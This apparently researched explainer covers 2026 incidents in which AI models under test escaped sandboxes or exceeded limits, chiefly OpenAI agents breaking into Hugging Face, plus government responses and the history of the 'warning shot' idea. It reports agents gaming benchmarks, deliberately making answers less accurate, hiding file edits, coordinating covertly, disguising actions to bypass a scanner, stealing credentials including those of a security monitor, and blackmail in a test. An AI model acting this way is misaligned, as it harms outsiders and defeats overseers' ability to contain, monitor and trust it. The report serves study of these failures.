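# Do AI developers' testing incidents count as warning shots, and how have governments responded?

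## What pre-release tests are, and what a warning shot is

An evaluation incident is an event in which an AI model under test affects systems or people outside the test, or gets past the limits testers set for it. During 2026, models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached real computer systems outside the tests. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" for the company and the world. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes that company's own cases as closer to an operational failure, a fault in how people had set up the tests, than to a failure of the models. Lawmakers, regulators, prosecutors and courts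 responded while that disagreement was unresolved.

### Why developers test models with protections switched off

Pre-release evaluation means testing a model's abilities and behaviour before its developer decides whether and how to release it. Much of this testing concerns dangerous abilities such as hacking, since a model that can find a weakness for a defender to repair can also find it for a thief. Knowing how well a model can hack helps its developer decide which requests to block and whom to give access. Anthropic began its cybersecurity tests in February 2025, when it ran its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. It has since added harder benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), including some that measure whether a model can find previously unknown weaknesses. Outside firms such as Irregular build and help run some of these tests, and government bodies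 such as AISI run their own.

The term "pre-release" is slightly imprecise because developers also run these tests on research models they never intend to sell. OpenAI says one of those models drove most of the Hugging Face attack.

The public version of a model is trained to refuse some requests, separate programs called classifiers screen for misuse, and the company monitors what users do with it. Testers often run the model with reduced safeguards, meaning without some of these protections. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that testers do this to measure the model's underlying capability. If a filter blocks half of a model's attempts, a low score partly reflects the filter, which wouldn't stop an attacker who got around it or stole the model.

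Developers run a model with the fewest safeguards during pre-release testing, when they know least about what it can do. Testers remove more safeguards in some tests than in others. The Claude models in Anthropic's incidents ran without classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training. Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes "deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. Anthropic concedes that testing without the usual safeguards is safe only if the containment holds, and adds that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did in these incidents.

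The tests therefore depend heavily on the sandbox, a computing environment that should keep the program being tested away from other systems and the internet. OpenAI uses isolated virtual computers in the cloud, which carry out the actions the model chooses but restrict what code it can run and whether its actions can affect anything outside. In most tests, sandboxes should also separate agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a command line or browser. Isolation protects outside systems from the model, and it also protects the test, because a model with internet access may look up the answers. But sandboxes are rarely sealed completely. Agents need software to do their work, so OpenAI let them use an internal service that fetched software packages and had its own internet access, which meant that a flaw in the service could break the isolation.

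### One task, from instruction to score

A standard exercise is capture-the-flag, which AI testers borrowed from competitions for human hackers. Suppose a tester sets up two virtual machines on a private network. One runs a program with a security weakness and holds a file containing the "flag", a secret string of letters and numbers. The AI agent works from the other machine. In a few lines, the tester tells it to retrieve the flag from the target machine and attack nothing else, but doesn't specify a method.

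The model writes a command, the sandbox runs it, and the model reads the output before writing the next one. After many rounds it finds the weakness, uses it to get into the target, reads the file and submits the string. A grading program gives the model one point if the string matches the correct one and zero otherwise. The model's benchmark score is the share of tasks on which it earned the point.

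The tester wanted to know whether the model could break into a machine, but the grading program checked only whether it had the string. That mismatch allows reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. OpenAI illustrates reward hacking with an old experiment in which an agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over without finishing the course.

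The same thing happens with flags. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its test records in 2025 and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked online for solutions to Cybench tasks. The tasks came from past competitions, and people had posted write-ups of many of them. GPT-5 found a write-up, copied the flag and submitted it, which earned full marks without the break-in the task required. CAISI counted three such cases for GPT-5, one for the earlier o3, and none for the other models it checked. On another benchmark, where the agent had to exploit one particular weakness to disable a server, several models overloaded the server instead.

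Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman (2025), who introduced these findings for CAISI, reported successful cheating in at least 0.3% of the Cybench records and at least 4.8% of those from the server benchmark. These figures count only cases in which cheating produced a passing score, and attempts are far more common. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had examined tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear trend as models became more capable. AISI counts as cheating any attempt at a shortcut that falls outside the task's scope or breaks its rules, whether or not it works. When AISI asked the models about such actions afterwards, the models described them as wrong less than half the time.

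A failed attempt hardly affects the accuracy of a score, but it matters a good deal for safety, because an agent that will look anywhere for a flag may look in other people's systems. One of AISI's tasks was impossible to solve because of a mistake in its set-up. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. This set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI thinks the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

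### Breakout, misconfiguration and harm to outsiders

In a breakout, a model gets past an isolation control that was in place. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, when they used previously unknown software flaws to reach the internet. In a misconfiguration, the control is missing because of a human mistake. Anthropic's three cases were misconfigurations. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

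The incident that AISI disclosed in August 2026 fits neither description. Its staff had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools as a real attacker would, and some agents then took unauthorised actions online. "This was not a case of a model escaping its secure test environment," AISI wrote in a statement that CyberScoop quoted.

A model that breaks out of a test environment gives evidence that it can get past a barrier and is ready to do so. If the testers left a way out by misconfiguring the environment, the incident is mainly evidence about them. It is still partly evidence about the model, because the testers' mistake doesn't determine what the model does once it is out. One of Anthropic's models recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and carried on, while a newer one stopped once it had worked out that its target was real. Anthropic acknowledges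 that there is no perfectly sharp line between operational failure and misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims or using means that its developer did not want.

Testing incidents also differ in who is harmed. An agent that attacks the grading program or the tester's own servers harms people who chose to run the test and can watch and stop it, but a company whose database an agent enters has not agreed to the test and may not know about the intrusion. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the activity. The sophistication of an escape does not predict the damage. A sophisticated breakout can end on the developer's own network, while the models in Anthropic's misconfigured tests used basic techniques to get into real companies' systems.

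### "Warning shot" in AI safety writing before 2026

In AI safety, a warning shot is an AI failure that is survivable but alarming enough to change people's minds. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) described AI systems that gradually gain influence over society, and thought people might not respond until they had seen a clear warning shot. He added that if developers become good at stopping small failures early, the medium-sized failures that would alarm people may never happen.

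A year later Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, defined a warning shot as an event that makes a substantial fraction of the people who matter, such as governments and AI researchers, substantially more worried about existential risk. By a substantial fraction he meant more than half of the current sceptics. He doubted that a failed AI takeover would be a warning shot, because he thought few systems would be capable enough to frighten people but too weak to succeed, and those systems would have reason to wait for a better chance. One commenter replied that the bar was too high, since even COVID-19 would probably not meet it for the risk of extinction from pandemics. The commenter expected many lesser misdeeds, such as AI systems embezzling money or threatening their users.

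In *How will the world respond to "AI x-risk warning shots"*, Kidd (2022) defined a warning shot as a widely broadcast signal of a possible catastrophe that is not itself the catastrophe. He dropped the requirement that anyone change their mind. He treated how governments would respond as an open question, on which COVID-19 and Hiroshima might offer some guidance. Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2022), answered that question in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*.

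In 2024, participants in an online AI safety forum discussed which events would convince which people. One suggested catching a model copying out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or passing coded messages to a compromised employee. Either event would show both technical skill and misalignment. A model that occasionally writes insecure code, or that talks about escape when a user prompts it to, would not show either very well.

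Another participant doubted that officials would react as researchers would. People in government and national security might conclude that something weird had happened and the company had caught and fixed it. They would worry more about an AI system that could devise new weapons of mass destruction, help someone break into critical infrastructure, or suddenly increase a country's military power. But none of these need involve a model acting against its developer's wishes, so they would make a weak case for work on that problem. Someone else proposed agreeing on the warning signs in advance. If intelligence analysts had told the president six months earlier which events would signal danger, officials would know how to interpret one when it happened.

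Participants also had some evidence that sceptics' views are hard to change. In a study that brought together people who disagreed about AI risk, the sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 0.1%. They expected to raise that estimate only to 0.25% even if escalating incidents killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage.

*What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, a 2024 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, criticizes the concept, arguing that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". On this account, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot by definition, so anyone can call the event a minor bug. People who say they are waiting for a warning shot are then saying only that they will believe in the risk when something convinces them of it. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, criticizes the political hope behind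 the phrase as a "fantasy of easy, free support" for AI safety.

### Three conditions

Gwern's charge of circularity is a good objection to any definition that, like Kokotajlo's, counts the people an event has persuaded. The objection is much weaker if the event and the reaction to it are judged separately. A warning shot in the full sense must then be evidence of a larger danger and do limited harm itself, and those who can act must recognise it and do so.

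An event is evidence for a danger if the event is more likely when the danger is real than when it is not, and the larger the ratio between the two probabilities, the stronger the evidence. Suppose the danger is that capable agents will force their way past barriers to finish a task. An agent using a connection somebody left open by mistake is very weak evidence for this danger, because an agent that would never force a barrier might well use the connection too. An agent defeating a working control is much stronger evidence. The main dispute about the 2026 incidents is whether they pass this test, and for which danger.

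The harm a warning shot causes must be small relative to the danger it warns about. *Will there be warning shots?*, a 2025 online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats COVID-19 as a warning shot about deliberately enhanced viruses, although the pandemic killed millions. A warning shot must also come while there is still a chance to prevent the larger event.

An event can be good evidence and still get no response, because the response depends on people. Gwern's example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in 2023. Sydney had no means of carrying out the threats, but Gwern took them as a sign of a deeper problem. Microsoft patched the behaviour, other people joked about it, and according to Gwern, nobody fixed the underlying fault. After a near miss, the lack of damage often reassures people who have reasons to carry on, and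 investigators list the earlier signs only years later, in an accident report.

The 2025 supplement has a longer list of neglected signs, including OpenAI's o1 model, which hacked its way to winning a capture-the-flag challenge, and describes the world's response as a "collective shrug". A sceptic could object that these episodes were weak evidence, since many took place in contrived laboratory settings and the behaviour appeared only some of the time. That objection is weaker for COVID-19, which showed what a new pathogen could do, wherever the virus came from. Yet, as the supplement points out, research that makes viruses more dangerous continued largely unrestricted. Recognition can also be partial, as when a developer rebuilds its test systems after an incident but a legislature does nothing, or the other way round.

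Some writers on AI policy use a narrower term, the "clean" warning shot, for an event in which AI is unambiguously at the centre. If a terrorist made a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, investigators might never establish how much the chatbot had contributed. According to the supplement, AI companies would probably reply that the danger came from people misusing the technology, and that the companies should hurry to build better defences. If a model chose a target and attacked it without instructions, there would be no terrorist to blame, but there might still be an engineer who had left a connection open.

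## Before July 2026: earlier incidents and the response they drew

Test incidents that came to light before 2026, such as o1's capture-the-flag hack and GPT-5's searches for answers, mostly stayed inside the test. In 2025 Anthropic revealed that Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in a controlled test when it faced retraining or replacement. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation cited that test in a letter of 30 July 2026 as one sign that models can act in ways their developers do not intend (ARI, 2026).

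By the start of 2026, officials were discussing in general terms the danger that AI could escape human control. On 8 January, Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked in the House of Lords what the British government was doing to keep advanced AI controllable. His question arose from a warning by the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about future AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (Hansard, 2026).

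In the same debate (Hansard, *AI Systems*, 2026), Lord Clement-Jones raised a different kind of case, an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and reported that November. Human attackers had used the company's model Claude as an agent to help with their hacking. This was misuse, because people chose the aim. In an evaluation incident, nobody running the test wants the model to break into an outsider's systems. Screening out hostile users would prevent some misuse, but it would not restrain a model that oversteps while its developer is testing it. The espionage campaign led to a congressional hearing, and in the first half of 2026 governments continued to do more about misuse than about models exceeding their instructions.

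### The Mythos Preview sandbox exit

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an account of the model's abilities and behaviour, describes how an early version escaped a sandbox during a test.

Accounts of this event differ on how much the model had been told to do. According to the system card, a simulated user told the model to try to escape and to find a way to message the researcher running the test. The sandbox could reach only a few approved services, but the model found a way from there to the wider internet and emailed the researcher. The system card contradicts two other accounts. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613* (2026) includes a news report that the model reached the internet "without authorisation".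 *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) gives the escape as an example of reckless, deceptive and unauthorised actions.

Without being asked, the model then posted details of its method on several hard-to-find but public websites, apparently to demonstrate its success.

The user told the model to escape, so a model with no inclination to do so would have tried just as hard as one that wanted to. The escape is therefore good evidence of ability but almost no evidence of inclination. The posting is better evidence of inclination, because publishing a way past a security barrier creates a risk that the task did not require. The AI Incident Database makes the same distinction in its entry, which covers the posting and excludes the escape and the email.

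Anthropic also said that the sandbox was separate from the machines that ran the model and held its weights, and that the model did not show that it could reach those weights or any internal company system. In a harder test by an outside evaluator, Mythos Preview failed to find any new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software.

Other incidents in the system card are better evidence of the model's inclinations than the escape, because they happened without anyone asking it to escape. One early version came across the exact answer to a question by a prohibited method, then reasoned that its final answer should not be too accurate. Another edited files it had no permission to change and kept the edits out of the change history. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it stopped all similar evaluations, including other people's, despite warnings to be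 careful.

Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all of them with earlier versions. It was fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. Anthropic still judged that Mythos Preview, its best-aligned model so far, probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. A more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong, and people tend to give it more freedom and watch it less closely.

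The company had delayed wide internal use of the model for a 24-hour safety check, a new step in its process. But it admits that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first gave them to staff. Much of the trouble occurred during long working sessions on networked computers, which its automated tests did not imitate well.

### Officials treat Mythos as a hacking problem

On the day the system card appeared, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several large banks to warn them about the model. Azhar, Méndez and Thomas (2026) report in *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* that the meeting was meant to make sure banks knew of the risk and were defending their systems. Their Reuters report does not mention the sandbox exit.

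Congress also examined Mythos as a cybersecurity issue. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* describes a private session between company representatives and the House Homeland Security Committee, amid questions about whether and how the federal government would use the model. On 4 June the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee held a public hearing on frontier models, agents and AI coding tools. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists among the witnesses a Google threat-intelligence executive and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

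European governments mainly wanted access to the models. In June, a British minister told the Lords that AISI had used Mythos and a later Anthropic model, Fable, before their release to identify risks (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By the beginning of that month, the European Commission had reached its own agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology on 29 April, thought policymakers were looking at only one of two dangers. They wanted officials to ask what a capable model would do when given a hard goal, some autonomy and imperfectly enforced limits. They also doubted that tests before release could be relied on so heavily. Anthropic had found signs in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested, and a model that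 recognises a test may behave differently outside it. Verma and Tkeshelashvili recommended releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and preparing to handle incidents.

Their argument doesn't depend on their mistake about the escape. The concealment and the unrequested shutdowns support it without the sandwich email.

### METR's 44 incidents

Similar behaviour was turning up at other companies. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its first Frontier Risk Report, covering February and March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, including how they themselves used those models.

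METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

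Part of the evidence about motive came from METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection of 44 real cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR drew 18 from its own tests of the companies' models and 24 from public documents, most of which it believes describe real use. Companies taking part in the assessment supplied the other two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misaligned behaviour.

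In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both overstepped its task and was deceptive in some way. In five, it took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so ordinary monitoring could have caught every case if someone had used it. That is reassuring about these incidents, but nobody can tell from detected incidents how many went undetected.

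The figure of 44 also doesn't measure how often agents misbehave, because METR had no total to compare it with. Anthropic, by contrast, could report a rate for its coding tool, where monitoring turned up clear cover-ups by Mythos Preview in fewer than one in a million transcripts. METR chose the 18 cases from its own tests because they looked interesting, out of more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, and 13 of those concerned Mythos Preview. Anthropic may simply have described its failures in more detail, since a company that published nothing would have contributed no public cases.

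The collection is more useful for showing what kind of misbehaviour occurs. METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish, or to appear to have finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. These findings agree with Anthropic's reading of the Mythos incidents but are not fully independent of it, because METR relied partly on Anthropic's descriptions.

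On 21 May, an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) used METR's report to argue that Congress had done little since Mythos appeared, and that the White House was concentrating on tests of products meant for the public while serious risks were growing inside the companies.

### The June measures and GPT-5.6 Sol

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) places the order in the context of the concern that Mythos had caused in Washington and Brussels. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Developers of models above a threshold, called "covered frontier models", could choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before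 releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly ruled out using this part to create a compulsory licence or approval.

It did not address how developers should contain models under test, and it created no duty to report incidents. It also tied the access period to a planned release, which fits poorly with a model that a company keeps for its own research. It told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, which would cover the spies of 2025 but assumes that the offender is human.

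Ten days later the government took much stronger action, again over misuse. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Five Democratic senators recount the episode in a letter released as *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). They say the undisclosed security concern behind the order turned out to be a narrow "jailbreak" finding. A jailbreak is a way to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The department lifted the restrictions fully on 30 June.

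Meanwhile METR was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI was about to release. METR usually measures a model by its time horizon, the number of hours a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR (2026) reported on 26 June that it could not measure Sol reliably, because it had detected more cheating than in any other public model tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer.

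METR estimated Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher figure is nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these figures robust. It added that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how much a model cheats, so some of Sol's cheating may be due to how the tests were written.

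OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR still found this somewhat reassuring overall, because OpenAI had caught and shared these cases, which suggested that it would also catch something worse. METR said it could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. This is a reasonable argument about monitoring, but it is weak evidence of containment, since a company can find an action in its logs after the damage is done.

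OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR said their review had not changed the report's conclusions, but warned readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

On the day METR published, OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration. In their letter, the senators give no reason for the limit and do not mention cheating. OpenAI described the GPT-5.6 models as a meaningful step up in cybersecurity ability.

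### OpenAI's long-running model

The closest public precedent for the Hugging Face attack was disclosed on 20 July, too late to serve as a warning. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company had paused internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox.

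In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the public benchmark's rules said to submit them on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model followed the benchmark's rules. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then posted its work publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the training method and later used it in record-setting entries.

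The harm was slight. Conflicting instructions partly explain why the model tried to reach GitHub, but not why it broke through a barrier to do so. The tester had asked Mythos Preview to escape, but no one had asked this model to, so this case is much better evidence that a capable agent may defeat a working control to finish a task. In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the computers that ran an evaluation. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised what it was doing, though its comments to the user openly stated that it was trying to bypass the scanner.

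OpenAI built new tests from these failures, trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the missed ones low-severity. OpenAI had restored limited access several weeks before publishing the account, and reported no serious circumvention by this model since then.

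Officials had no time to act on any of this. OpenAI described the long-running model on 20 July and announced its part in the Hugging Face attack the next day. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, thezvi estimates that the attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while". The earliest of Anthropic's three intrusions dated from April, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), but the company did not disclose it until 30 July.

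## July 2026: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

About six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents in training were exchanging messages and using the internet, both without permission. OpenAI published the fullest account of those weeks in a technical report on 26 August 2026. The same day, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which covers what the agents did and why.

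### Warnings in May and June

The first signs came during training and involved Artifactory, the internal package service from which sandboxed agents fetched software. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but left a file there.

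On 12 May another agent was missing a protein database file. It worked out that other agents might have the file and might see a note on the package service, so it wrote one: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents came across such notes and began writing their own. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but OpenAI had given them all the same login to the service, so they could exchange notes without breaking into anything.

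By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the package service, partly by using information from the board. The same day, agents in a separate training job that had some internet access found login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. They used the tokens to access those users' accounts, create a repository on Hugging Face and run a small relay program there. The July attack came more than six weeks later, and OpenAI has no evidence connecting it to this episode.

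A team noticed the board and the forbidden internet access in late May. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know about the board or what it meant.

Meanwhile training continued, which may have made the problem worse. The research model that later drove the attack was being trained while the board and the route to the internet were available. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs and found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them as the run went on. The rate of unauthorised messages stayed about level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply.

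Some of this behaviour earned rewards. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original and copied it exactly, and the high score reinforced the behaviour.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks, gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff who responded traced the activity to the ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

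The missed signal in June is the hardest to excuse, because the monitoring worked and the responders correctly identified the cause two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's servers. In May, the people who saw the problem may not have known whom to tell.

### The outage and the restart

The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic knocked out the package service late on 4 July. The next day, after another alert, responders found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised, along with other evidence that agents had taken control of the service. They took the service offline. Over 5 and 6 July they withdrew the shared login, blocked the route agents had used to become administrators and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory.

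These measures closed particular holes. OpenAI says it did not yet understand the broader implications of the board and the internet access, and it restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), agents used the rebuilt service to reach the internet again, less than two days after it came online. Later that day they found a new way to leave each other messages.

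The agents had now escaped twice through the same service, using a different flaw each time, so a single bug could not explain both breakouts. OpenAI had also kept the basic arrangement, in which agents without internet access shared a service that had it.

### Three days inside Hugging Face

On 9 July agents took over a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a more convenient base on the internet. The next day an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board.

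Early on Saturday 11 July, an agent got one of Hugging Face's servers to disclose internal data, including credentials for the company's systems. By that afternoon, agents were running their own commands on the servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one server process to administrator-level access across several clusters of linked computers.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running at the same moment, including all those that the METR and Redwood analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they think an outside process shut the agents down, because so many were unlikely to have used up their computing budgets together. The shutdown was apparently accidental, and the remaining agents kept collecting credentials and private data until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

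Hugging Face had spotted the intrusion with the help of its own AI system, which searches security data for unusual patterns. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack run from start to finish by autonomous AI agents. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model the agents used.

Hugging Face said it first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Its staff then used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. OpenAI had turned off such safeguards in the attacking agents for the test.

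*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The starting date is earlier because the reconstruction includes the agents' preparations on other companies' services.

### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the notice, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data.

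At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials on the company's research network. Nothing at that point suggested a link to Hugging Face. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. On 20 July, while reviewing files the agents had stored on an outside service, they found Hugging Face credentials and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them.

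Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and had found the address of OpenAI's package service while investigating. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials and was told that they no longer worked. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

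In that announcement, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true of the alert on 19 July, but that alert concerned a later attack on OpenAI's own network. The technical report treats that attack as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, they would not have triggered the alert, and discovery of the break-in might have depended on Hugging Face.

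The delays at each step were as follows.

| From | To | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| First message between agents, 12 May | An OpenAI team notices the activity, late May | About two weeks |
| The team notices the activity, late May | First breach of Hugging Face, 11 July | About six weeks |
| Agents gain control of the package service, 26 June | OpenAI's first alert, 27 June | About a day |
| OpenAI's first alert, 27 June | OpenAI takes the service offline, 5 July | 8 days |
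| OpenAI takes the service offline, 5 July | Tests resume, 7 July | 2 days |
| Tests resume, 7 July | Agents regain internet access, 8 July | A day at most |
| Agents regain internet access, 8 July | First breach of Hugging Face, 11 July | 3 days |
| First breach of Hugging Face, 11 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out, 13 July | 2 days |
| First breach of Hugging Face, 11 July | OpenAI's alert about its own network, 19 July | 8 days |
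| Hugging Face's public notice, 16 July | OpenAI makes the connection, 20 July | 4 days |
| OpenAI makes the connection, 20 July | OpenAI's public disclosure, 21 July | 1 day |

OpenAI believes it could have acted during the three days before the breach. It has monitors that read an agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. Before July, it ran them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. According to OpenAI, the system it now uses would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

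This estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring for the kinds of behaviour the incident revealed. Paging staff also helps only if they act. On 27 June, staff received an alert, understood where it came from and let the run continue.

### What the agents reached

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production servers, the computers that run the live service. They gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's databases, cloud accounts, internal network and messaging system, as well as dozens of keys to other companies' services.

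Agents copied rows from private datasets onto public Hugging Face pages, which they were using to pass material to one another. They also altered one of the company's private code repositories and proposed a change to the software in it. The proposal was closed before any of it reached the live product.

The agents had enough access to do much more damage than they did. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models, datasets or applications on its platform, and it checked that the software it distributes was clean. Many developers download models from Hugging Face, so an attacker who altered those files could have reached their computers too. According to the reconstruction that Schneier quotes, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets connected with the test.

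The incident also affected other companies' customers. On 28 July, OpenAI said its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services as part of the incident. They used one account as a relay and another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI had also found a few such cases in other evaluations. Modal confirmed that the agents had compromised one customer's application but not Modal's own platform.

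The agents did more lasting damage to OpenAI's own research systems. From 9 July, some tried to replace a trusted program used in the tests with one of their own. They got their program into the package service's store, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other system had run it. On 13 July, agents stole a key that let them make themselves administrators of the rebuilt package service.

On 19 July the agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster. They read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and changed network settings, which may have opened part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to internet traffic. The secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which had raised the alert less than three hours earlier. Much of this happened in the five and a half hours between the alert and the decision to stop the runs. Three minutes before staff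 began stopping the runs, an agent solved one of its hacking challenges in the intended way.

During the cleanup, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. They also disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages, and OpenAI rebuilt the cluster. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

### The two models

OpenAI's first announcement attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggested that the company planned to release the second model. A week later, OpenAI said it had never intended to release this model, which a small number of staff used for internal research. The model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, among other things.

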